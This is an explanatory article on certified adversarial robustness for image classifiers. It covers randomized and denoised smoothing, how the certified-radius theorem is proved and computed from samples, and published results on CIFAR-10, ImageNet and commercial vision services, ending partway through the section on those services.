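# Certified adversarial robustness from pretrained models: guarantees, costs and limits

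## What is a certified robustness guarantee, and why start from a pretrained model?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A classifier that makes few mistakes on ordinary photographs may still fail on one that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known case in which noise too faint for a person to notice makes a network label a photograph of a panda "gibbon".

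Certified defences rule out such failures by proof. For a given image, a certified defence returns a label and a distance, with a proof that no alteration smaller than that distance can change the label. The first certified defences needed networks designed or trained for the purpose. Since 2020, researchers have also built them from pretrained models, which are networks already trained for another task. The usual method makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, cleans them with a denoiser (a network that removes noise), and counts the labels that an ordinary classifier gives to the cleaned copies.

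### Attacks, norms and test sets

Attackers find adversarial examples with much the same arithmetic that trains a network. Training computes how the error changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attack holds the weights fixed, computes how the error changes with each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeats this in small steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the permitted range of change. Biggio et al. and Szegedy et al. independently developed gradient attacks in 2013, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025).

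A threat model is the set of changes an attacker is assumed to be able to make, usually together with an assumption about what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's full design and weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, but according to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, observes that work on certification mostly assumes a white-box attacker. Guarantees proved under that assumption hold even when the model is public.

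Two measures of the size of a change are common. If δ₁, …, δ_d are the changes to an image's d colour values, on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), the ℓ2 norm is √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and changed images. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest |δᵢ|, however many other values change.

Most results in this field are measured on two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and an image at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Certificates can be slow to compute, so researchers often certify only a sample of ImageNet. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used 500 images, so one percentage point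 in its ImageNet results is five images.

Cohen and colleagues also illustrate the size of an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.0. Digital images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, and a perturbation of this size can change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8 (counting one colour value per pixel). Spread evenly over a whole image, it changes every value by about 4.6 levels in CIFAR-10 but only about two thirds of a level in ImageNet. A given ℓ2 radius is therefore a weaker guarantee for a large image than for a small one, at least against changes that cover the whole image. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms also permit quite different changes. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, lets every value change by eight levels at once, which can add up to an ℓ2 size of about 1.7.

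Neither norm describes everything that real attackers do. NIST summarises a study of a commercial phishing web page detector, which attackers evaded by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. Such changes can easily be far larger than any radius in this literature.

### Defences that survived attack, and defences with a proof

An empirical defence is one that has withstood the attacks tried on it so far. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well AI agents can break published defences, sorts most empirical defences into three approaches: training the network on adversarial examples, adding a second classifier that detects and rejects them, and "purifying" the input to remove the perturbation. It counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. Breaking a defence no longer always takes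 a specialist. In the conference version of the paper, the strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it used.

Some empirical defences have held up, above all adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) puts the best empirical result on CIFAR-10 at 74% accuracy under attack, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. That figure is an upper limit on the network's true robustness, since a better attack could lower it. Certification gives a lower limit on the same quantity by counting only the images for which a proof exists, so the count could rise with better proofs.

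Every certified result involves three quantities. The certified radius of an input is the size below which no perturbation can change the certified prediction. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed test inputs. A made-up test set of five images shows how they are related.

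| Image | Label correct? | Certified radius | Counts at ε = 0.5? | Counts at ε = 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1.30 | yes | yes |
| B | yes | 0.70 | yes | no |
| C | yes | 0.55 | yes | no |
| D | yes | 0.20 | no | no |
| E | no | 0.90 | no | no |

Clean accuracy here is 4/5, or 80%. Certified accuracy is 3/5, or 60%, at a radius of 0.5, and 1/5, or 20%, at a radius of 1.0. Image D doesn't count at 0.5, although nobody has found an attack on it. An attack may exist, or the proof method may be too loose to rule one out. Image E never counts, whatever its radius, because its predicted label is wrong. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong at an input stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Outside a test set, the correct labels aren't available, so a user gets the radius without knowing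 whether the prediction is right.

### Three ways to prove a radius

Bound propagation follows a whole range of inputs through the network. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with an interval, the original value plus or minus ε. The next layer computes weighted sums of these values, so its lowest possible output combines the lower ends of the intervals with positive weights and the upper ends of those with negative weights. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this step through every layer gives an interval for each class score. If the lowest possible score of the winning class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within ε changes the label. However, the method does not track how values depend on one another. If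 two neurons both compute 2a − b, their difference is always zero, but the intervals allow anything from −0.6 to 0.6, and this looseness builds up with depth. Li and colleagues report that the method takes about as much computation as running the network, and that its bounds are too loose to be useful on ImageNet models. Tighter versions replace the intervals with systems of linear inequalities, which require more computation. Exact verification is NP-complete, which in practice limits it to fairly small networks.

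Lipschitz-bounded networks rely on a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If the input moves by a distance r, the vector of class scores moves by at most L·r. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin M, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than M/(√2·L) can close the gap. Computing M takes one run of the network. Keeping L small is harder. A quick estimate multiplies the constants of the individual layers, and for a network of twenty layers that can each double a change, the product is about a million. A margin of 10 would then certify a radius below 0.00001. Designers therefore build layers whose constant is at most 1, for instance from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and they add a training loss that widens the margins. On one CIFAR-10 image tested by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary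 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 and lost all of it within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

Randomized smoothing does not constrain the network's internals. It makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the noise level) to every value in each copy, and labels each copy with an existing classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that the noise level and the vote shares determine a certified ℓ2 radius, which grows as the vote becomes more lopsided. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier on its own is as fragile as before. Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large network exactly, so the method estimates them from a sample, and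 each certificate has a small, chosen probability of being false.

Of these methods, only randomized smoothing can treat a large existing network as a black box. Its theorem assumes nothing about how the base classifier arrives at a label, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that it makes changes only before the input layer and after the output layer. Bound propagation and Lipschitz methods need every weight and a valid rule for every type of layer. Even with full access, they seldom certify much about an ordinary network, because standard training does not encourage tight intervals or a small Lipschitz constant. Li and colleagues found that networks trained for one certification method often do badly under another.

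Architecture is another obstacle. Many of the strongest image classifiers are transformers, which rely on attention layers, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older standard design for images. Size is less of a barrier than it was, since recent Lipschitz designs extend to billion-parameter models, but those networks still need the special layers and training.

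A smoothing certificate needs only black-box access to the classifier to be valid, but the radius it certifies may be small. A network trained only on clean photographs tends to mislabel very noisy ones, so its votes spread across classes and the radius shrinks, often to zero. Cohen and colleagues addressed this by training the base classifier on noisy images. Removing the noise with a denoiser before classification makes that training unnecessary.

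### The case for starting from a pretrained model

Training for certification takes a lot of compute, and the original form of smoothing requires a separate network for each noise level. The best noise level depends on the radius one hopes to certify. The resulting networks are also less accurate. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, tabulate earlier ImageNet classifiers built specially for smoothing. At the settings that did best for a radius of 0.5, none had a clean accuracy above 68%. Their own system, which combined a released denoiser and a released classifier without further training, reached 82.8% clean accuracy at the same radius. The comparison is uneven because their classifier was larger than most of the others and was trained on extra data. But the pretrained approach lets researchers use such models without repeating that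 training with noise added, which few research groups could do, because the denoiser removes the noise before classification.

Pretrained classifiers and denoisers already exist, and other people keep improving them for their own purposes. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used has 305 million parameters and labels 88.6% of clean validation images correctly. Their denoiser is a diffusion model, a model trained to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, and its developers built it to generate images. The smoothing theorem holds for any classifier and denoiser, so anyone can swap in a better version of either and compute new certificates with the same procedure.

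Retraining a model to get a guarantee can be impractical or impossible even for people who have the money for it. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the approach, describes two such cases. A company that sells image classification over the internet may want to offer a robust version without having to maintain, retrain and validate a second model. A customer of that company may want a guarantee but can only send pictures and read labels, with no access to the network. For the company, the weights can help in training a denoiser suited to its classifier. For the customer, Salman and colleagues trained denoisers using other, openly available classifiers and found that they also worked in front of models they had not been trained with. They tried this on the commercial services of Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, and obtained certificates for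 the combined systems without access to the networks behind them.

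## How does voting over noisy copies of an input give a provable radius?

Write f for the base classifier, x for an image and ε for the Gaussian noise, of level σ, that smoothing adds to it. The smoothed classifier g is then

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector for an ImageNet image has an ℓ2 norm of about 194 (0.5 times the square root of 150,528), while certified radii are mostly below 4. But the noise spreads over all 150,528 dimensions, and its standard deviation along the one direction an attacker picks is only σ. An attack must therefore be fairly large compared with σ to shift many votes, and the certified radius is a modest multiple of σ.

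### The theorem

Suppose f returns its most likely class, A, with probability p_A under noise, and the runner-up, B, with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every perturbation of x with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.09. Shares below one half give negative values, such as Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. If there are only two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A, so the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

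If the vote shares stay the same, doubling σ doubles the radius. But more noise also makes the images harder to recognise, which usually reduces the winning class's lead, so the best σ balances these two effects. The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, but p_A reaches 1 only if f returns A for almost every possible input.

The input dimension does not appear in the formula, although it does limit how much noise a classifier can tolerate. The theorem holds even if f is random. It also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, so it can be used when the exact probabilities cannot be computed.

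### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The classifier f receives points from a Gaussian cloud centred on x. When an attacker adds a perturbation δ of size r, the cloud keeps its shape but its centre moves to x + δ. The proof assumes only that f labels a share p_A of the original cloud as A. Consider the smallest share of the shifted cloud that any classifier meeting this assumption could label A. If that share is still more than half, the prediction is guaranteed to remain A.

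The inputs that f labels A form a region that must hold p_A of the original cloud's probability. In the worst case, it holds as little as possible of the shifted cloud's probability. At any point z, the ratio of the shifted density to the original one is exp(δ·z/σ² + a constant), where δ·z measures how far z lies in the direction of the attack. The ratio is low on the side of x opposite the attack and high on the side toward it, and moving at right angles to δ doesn't change it.

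The worst region is built by adding points in order of increasing ratio until it holds p_A of the original cloud. This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, which here is perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same share of the original cloud must replace some of these points with points beyond the boundary. Those points have higher ratios, so the replacement can only increase the region's share of the shifted cloud. Cohen and colleagues took this argument from the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses at a fixed rate of false alarms.

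What remains is one-dimensional. For the half-space to hold a share p_A of the original cloud, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud a distance r towards the boundary, and the half-space then holds a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

of the shifted cloud. This is more than one half as long as the centre has not reached the boundary, that is, as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, for example, the boundary is 0.64 away. A perturbation of size 0.3 can reduce A's share from 90% to 75% at worst, and only one of size 0.64 could bring it down to 50%.

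With more than two classes, the worst case has a second half-space, for class B, on the side the attack moves towards. When the attack shifts the cloud by a distance r, A's share can fall to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and B's can rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Setting these equal and solving for r gives the general formula for R.

### How tight the bound is

Researchers had obtained certificates from added noise before 2019, but with smaller radii. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first certificates that worked on an ImageNet-sized network. Differential privacy adds enough noise to statistics released from a database that changing one record barely alters the distribution of the results. The paper treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records, so a small change to the pixels could only slightly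 alter the distribution of the network's answers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) improved the bound using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The method calculated how far the vote distribution would have to move before another class could lead, and compared that with how far a perturbation of a given size could move it.

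Three formulas give different radii for the same classifier and the same vote of 99% to 1%: about 0.55σ from Lecuyer and colleagues, about 1.91σ from Li, Wang and colleagues, and 2.33σ from Cohen and colleagues.

R is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any perturbation larger than R, some base classifier has exactly the given vote shares but a smoothed prediction that changes under that perturbation. The half-space classifier from the proof is an example.

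For a particular network, however, the true robust radius can be much larger than R. If f is a two-class linear classifier, its boundary is flat, smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged, and R is exactly the distance to the boundary. But suppose inputs are single numbers, σ = 1, and f returns class B between −0.66 and 0.66 and class A everywhere else. At zero, A wins with about 51% of the votes. Moving in either direction puts more of the noise outside B's interval, so A's lead grows and no perturbation changes the prediction. The theorem still certifies a radius of only 0.025, because a 51% vote is also consistent with a flat boundary very close by.

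Knowing more about f can close some of this gap. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives larger radii for base classifiers whose Lipschitz constant is known, though a tight value is seldom available for a large network.

### The Lipschitz view

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman et al., 2019) gives a shorter proof of the same radius. For any class, let p(x) be the probability that f returns it under noise. The paper shows that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, so moving the input by r changes it by at most r/σ. The leading class's value can fall and the runner-up's can rise by at most r/σ each, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2r/σ. The leading class therefore stays ahead while r is less than σ/2 times the initial gap, which is R.

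Because of the conversion by Φ⁻¹, the certified radius has no upper limit. Salman, Yang and colleagues also bounded how fast the raw probability p(x) can change, but that bound can never certify more than about 0.63σ, even for a nearly unanimous vote. Probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to shift, and Φ⁻¹ accounts for this by stretching both ends of the scale.

Brau and colleagues use this result to connect smoothing with Lipschitz-bounded networks. Both methods divide a margin between two scores by a known rate of change, but in a smoothed classifier that rate comes from averaging over noise and depends only on σ.

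Two recent papers state the property in practical forms. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) shows that, for any architecture, a class with vote share p at x has a share between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) at every point within a distance r. At σ = 0.5, a class with 99% of the votes at x keeps at least 90.8% everywhere within a distance of 0.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) works with σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the radius in the two-class formula and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Moving the input therefore reduces the radius by at most the distance moved. If an image has a radius of 1.2, any image at a distance of 0.3 from it has a radius of at least 0.9.

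### Computing a certificate from samples

The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps, and its default settings have become standard.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Convert the count into a lower bound on p_A, using a method that overestimates p_A with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
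4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Using separate samples to pick the class and to measure its share avoids a bias. The class with the most votes in a sample often leads partly by chance, so those same votes would tend to overstate its share. If the small sample picks the wrong class, the guarantee still holds. That class has a probability of at most one half, so the bound in step 3 exceeds one half with probability at most α, and otherwise the procedure abstains.

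Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard tool for estimating a proportion. Suppose the candidate gets k of n votes. For any assumed value of p_A, one can compute the chance of getting at least k votes. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound is the value of p_A at which this chance is exactly α. It rules out smaller values because they would make the chance less than α. Software finds the bound numerically because it generally has no closed formula, as *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) notes while developing an approximation that takes less computation.

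If 99,000 of 100,000 votes on an image go to the candidate, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the observed share is 0.99 and the lower bound on p_A is about 0.98899. Since Φ⁻¹(0.98899) is about 2.290, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.290, or about 1.145. If p_A were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so sampling error reduces it by only about 0.018. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the observed share is the same, but the lower bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to about 0.99.

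The failure probability α applies to the certification procedure as a whole. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that confidence intervals give no guarantee about any individual estimate once it has been computed. Certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 should produce at most ten false certificates on average, with no way to tell which they are. Published certified accuracies usually do not account for this, which is why Cohen and colleagues call their own figures "approximate". Their correction, applied to a certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images, gives a lower limit of about 48% with 99.9% confidence.

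Step 4 simplifies the theorem by replacing p_B with 1 − p_A, as if every vote not cast for the candidate had gone to a single rival. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) explains that this common practice avoids a second interval estimate. It can also reduce the certified radius. If A has 70% of the votes and B has 20%, the full formula gives 0.68σ and the simplified one 0.52σ. If A leads with 40% and no other class has more than 10%, the full formula gives 0.51σ and the simplified one certifies no radius. Cohen and colleagues accepted the smaller radius because the remaining votes tended to go mostly to one runner-up.

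Estimating p_B separately is difficult because any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes might be the runner-up, so a valid procedure has to bound all their probabilities at once. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of classes and so loosens every bound. Delattre and colleagues warn that dividing α by two, for A and B only, is not enough, and they find errors in how two earlier papers, one of them Voráček's, divided α. Their method merges the unlikely classes into one group, so far fewer bounds have to hold at once.

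### Predicting without certifying

Predicting only the label takes far fewer samples than certifying a radius. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues classifies n noisy copies and compares the counts of the two leading classes. It returns the leader only if a statistical test shows that so large a lead would be unlikely if the two classes were equally probable, and otherwise it abstains. The chance of returning a class other than g(x) is again at most α. If 100 votes are split between two classes and α is 0.001, the leader needs at least 67 votes. The same 67 votes would certify a radius of only about 0.03σ.

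On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, this procedure labelled 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12% when it used 100 copies of each image. With 10,000 copies, it labelled 69% correctly and abstained on 1%. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that the smoothed classifier would have mislabelled, so using fewer copies reduced accuracy only slightly.

An attacker can exploit the abstentions. A perturbation just inside the certified radius may bring the vote close to even, and a procedure that relies on a sample of votes will then often abstain. The theorem guarantees that A still has the highest probability, but not that a few hundred votes will be enough to show it. Where this matters, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a chosen margin over the other classes.

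### Why certified accuracy drops to zero

Even a perfect vote certifies only a limited radius. If all n copies receive the same label, the chance of that result is p_A multiplied by itself n times. Setting p_Aⁿ equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n), and therefore a largest possible radius of

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

At α = 0.001 the limit depends on the number of samples as follows.

| Samples | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Largest certifiable radius |
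|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in sampling adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million. This limit comes entirely from the sampling. A classifier that returned A for every input would be robust at any distance, but 100,000 samples would still certify it only to 3.81σ.

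Plots of certified accuracy therefore decline gradually as the radius grows and then fall abruptly to zero. The drop occurs at the largest radius that the number of samples can certify, and attacks beyond it may or may not succeed. Voráček traces part of the drop to the Clopper-Pearson lower bound, which is looser than necessary when p_A is close to 1. Since n votes have only n + 1 possible counts, the bound can take only n + 1 values, and none of them exceeds α^(1/n). Voráček instead draws one extra random number to choose a point between neighbouring bounds. The failure probability is then exactly α, and no other valid interval is better. The gain is largest for nearly unanimous votes.

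### The ImageNet results of 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained each base classifier at the noise level they used for certification. Certified accuracy fell when the training and certification noise levels differed, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. The base classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The table gives the percentage of the 500 test images certified at each radius, along with the sampling limit for 100,000 copies.

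| σ | Sampling limit | Clean accuracy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The best certified accuracies were 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. No other certified defence had been shown to work on full-sized ImageNet images, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. But certifying larger radii reduced accuracy on unperturbed images, and any classifier that could certify predictions at 3.0 got fewer than half of those images right.

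The paper's summary table wrongly attributes the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 to the classifier with σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57%. The sampling limit prevents that classifier from certifying any radius above 1.91. The detailed results show that the 19% comes from the classifier with σ = 1.0, which has a clean accuracy of 44%.

Because the bound is already tight, improving on this baseline mainly required base classifiers that do better on noisy images. Salman, Yang and colleagues kept the certification procedure and the ResNet-50 architecture and changed only the training, using adversarial examples designed to fool the smoothed classifier. This raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

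## How can a classifier be certified without retraining it?

The classifiers behind these results were all trained on noisy images, unlike ordinary classifiers. At σ = 0.25, the noise on each colour value has a standard deviation of about 64 of the 256 levels. Cohen and colleagues point out that images this noisy hardly overlap with the natural photographs in a training set, so standard training does not prepare a network to label them correctly.

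When Salman and colleagues smoothed a plain ResNet-50 directly, they could certify only 4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Certifying that radius with σ = 0.25 requires the base classifier to label at least 97.7% of the noisy copies correctly, since Φ(0.5/0.25) is 0.977. Doubling σ lowers the requirement to 84% but makes every copy harder to recognise. Smaller radii need less noise, and they certified 32% of images at 0.25 with the same network.

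Noise can also make the wrong label the most common one. In an illustration by Salman and colleagues, a classifier labels four of six noisy copies of an elephant image "cup".

### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Their remedy, denoised smoothing, cleans each noisy copy before the classifier sees it. If D is the denoiser and F the pretrained classifier, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c for which P(F(D(x + ε)) = c) is largest.

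Adding a denoiser in front of a classifier requires no new proof, because the smoothing theorem holds for any function from images to labels, and the combination is one. The top-class probability p_A becomes the share of noisy copies that the classifier F labels A after denoising. A poor denoiser reduces p_A and the certified radius, but the certificate remains valid.

The denoiser also has an easier task than the "purifying" defences that attackers have often broken. Those defences try to remove a perturbation that an attacker may have designed to survive them, whereas the denoiser has to remove only Gaussian noise of known strength that the defender has just added. Even if the attacker's perturbation passes through the denoiser intact, it can't shift many votes, because the noise has already made the original and altered images hard to tell apart. With σ = 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.1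 can change the probability of any label by at most about eight percentage points, whatever processing follows.

A reviewer of Salman and colleagues' paper wanted evidence that the defence holds when the attacker has access to the denoiser. The theorem covers that case, as long as the defender draws the noise after the attacker has chosen the image.

The noise must be added before the denoiser runs for the certified radius to apply to the original image. If the denoiser ran first, the radius would apply to changes in its output, and a small change to the original image might cause a larger change there.

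The certificate covers the whole system of noise, denoiser, classifier and vote, so it does not apply when a picture is sent straight to the original classifier.

### Two ways to train the denoiser

Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers with two objectives. The first is mean squared error, the usual objective for image denoising:

L_MSE = average of ‖D(x + ε) − x‖²,

where the average runs over training images and random noise. It rewards the denoiser for returning an image close to the original and makes no use of the classifier.

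The second objective, stability, rewards the denoiser for preserving the classifier's answer:

L_Stab = average of ℓ(F(D(x + ε)), f(x)).

Here f(x) is the label the classifier gives the clean image, F(D(x + ε)) is the class probabilities it gives the denoised image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to f(x). If the classifier labels the clean image "elephant" and gives that class a probability of 0.2 after denoising, the loss is about 1.6, compared with about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. Training changes only the denoiser and needs no human labels, but if the classifier mislabels a clean image, the denoiser learns to preserve that mistake.

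Salman and colleagues also combined the two, training a denoiser on mean squared error first and then fine-tuning it for stability.

Denoisers trained for stability certified more images than those trained only on mean squared error, even though their output looked worse. The two training objectives suggest why. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which tends to be blurred. Squared error also weights every pixel equally, whether or not the classifier relies on it, while the stability objective penalises only errors that affect the classifier's answer. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) adds that denoised images differ from the clean ones the classifier was trained on. Stability training makes the classifier's predictions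 less sensitive to that difference.

The method avoids retraining the classifier but still requires training a denoiser. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) lists as a limitation that each type and strength of noise needs its own denoiser, a requirement that diffusion models later removed for Gaussian noise. Training also takes many images. *DE-CROP* (2022) found that denoisers overfit when only a small part of the classifier's training data was available, and that standard remedies such as weight decay and data augmentation helped only a little.

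### Results with and without access to the weights

Training the denoiser for stability normally requires the classifier's weights, because the defender must work out how a change in the denoiser affects the classifier's output. Salman and colleagues call this the white-box setting, using the term for the defender's access to the classifier, whereas in a threat model it describes the attacker's. In the black-box setting, the defender doesn't have the weights and can either train the denoiser on mean squared error alone or train it for stability against surrogates, which are other classifiers whose weights are available.

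The table gives the percentage of test images that Salman and colleagues certified at each radius, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

| System | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no denoiser | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, black-box | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| ImageNet, white-box | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, no denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
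| CIFAR-10, black-box | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, white-box | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 13 |

On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, a denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 31% without access to the classifier's weights and to 33% with it. Access to the weights mattered far more on CIFAR-10, where it raised certified accuracy at the same radius from 20% to 41%.

Training the classifier on noise still worked much better. In the same ImageNet comparison, a noise-trained ResNet-50 certified 52% of images at a radius of 0.5, slightly more than the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported. The reviewers disagreed about how much the gap between the two methods mattered. One thought it left the new method "far behind being useful", while another found it acceptable in a first attempt to certify pretrained classifiers. A third noticed that the gap was wider for ResNet-50 than for the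 smaller ResNet-18, and worried that the method would not scale. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues built a system with a much larger classifier, and their results suggest that the denoisers of 2020 were a large part of the problem.

### Training from the classifier's answers alone

Surrogates help only if the defender can find suitable ones. In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) argue that finding them requires knowing what kind of model is being defended and what it does, which may be difficult in a specialised field such as medicine. They instead trained the denoiser using only the hidden classifier's outputs.

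The method estimates the missing gradient by changing the classifier's input slightly in random directions and measuring how much the loss changes for each one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a limited number of random directions gives a very noisy estimate. With 192 directions per image, the resulting system certified only 5.06% of images at a radius of 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues therefore placed an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier. Its encoder compresses the denoised image to 192 numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers back into an image for the classifier. The defender has the encoder's weights and can compute its gradients exactly, so only the 192 numbers have to be tested by trial and error, which takes as few as one small change to each. With the autoencoder, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 35.50%.

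White-box denoised smoothing reached 30.22% in the same experiment. This is lower than the 41% in the table above, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues used a single noise level of 0.5. The method without access to the weights did better because of its autoencoder, which seems to act as extra smoothing. Adding the autoencoder to the white-box version raised its result to 38.50%. A noise-trained classifier reached 41.19%.

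Black-box training requires a very large number of queries. Each pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 9.6 million queries, at a minimum of 192 per image, and the training schedule has 600 passes. At the reported 29 minutes per pass, training would take about 12 days on one graphics processor, compared with ten hours for the white-box version. The classifier also has to return scores, not just a label, because a tiny change to an image seldom changes the label. The method is practical for a company that wants to protect its own model without disclosing it to the team building the defence, but a customer who pays for each query could hardly afford it.

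### Four commercial vision services

Salman and colleagues tested the Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai services on 100 random images from the ImageNet validation set. They estimated the vote for each image from 100 noisy copies, with σ = 0.25.

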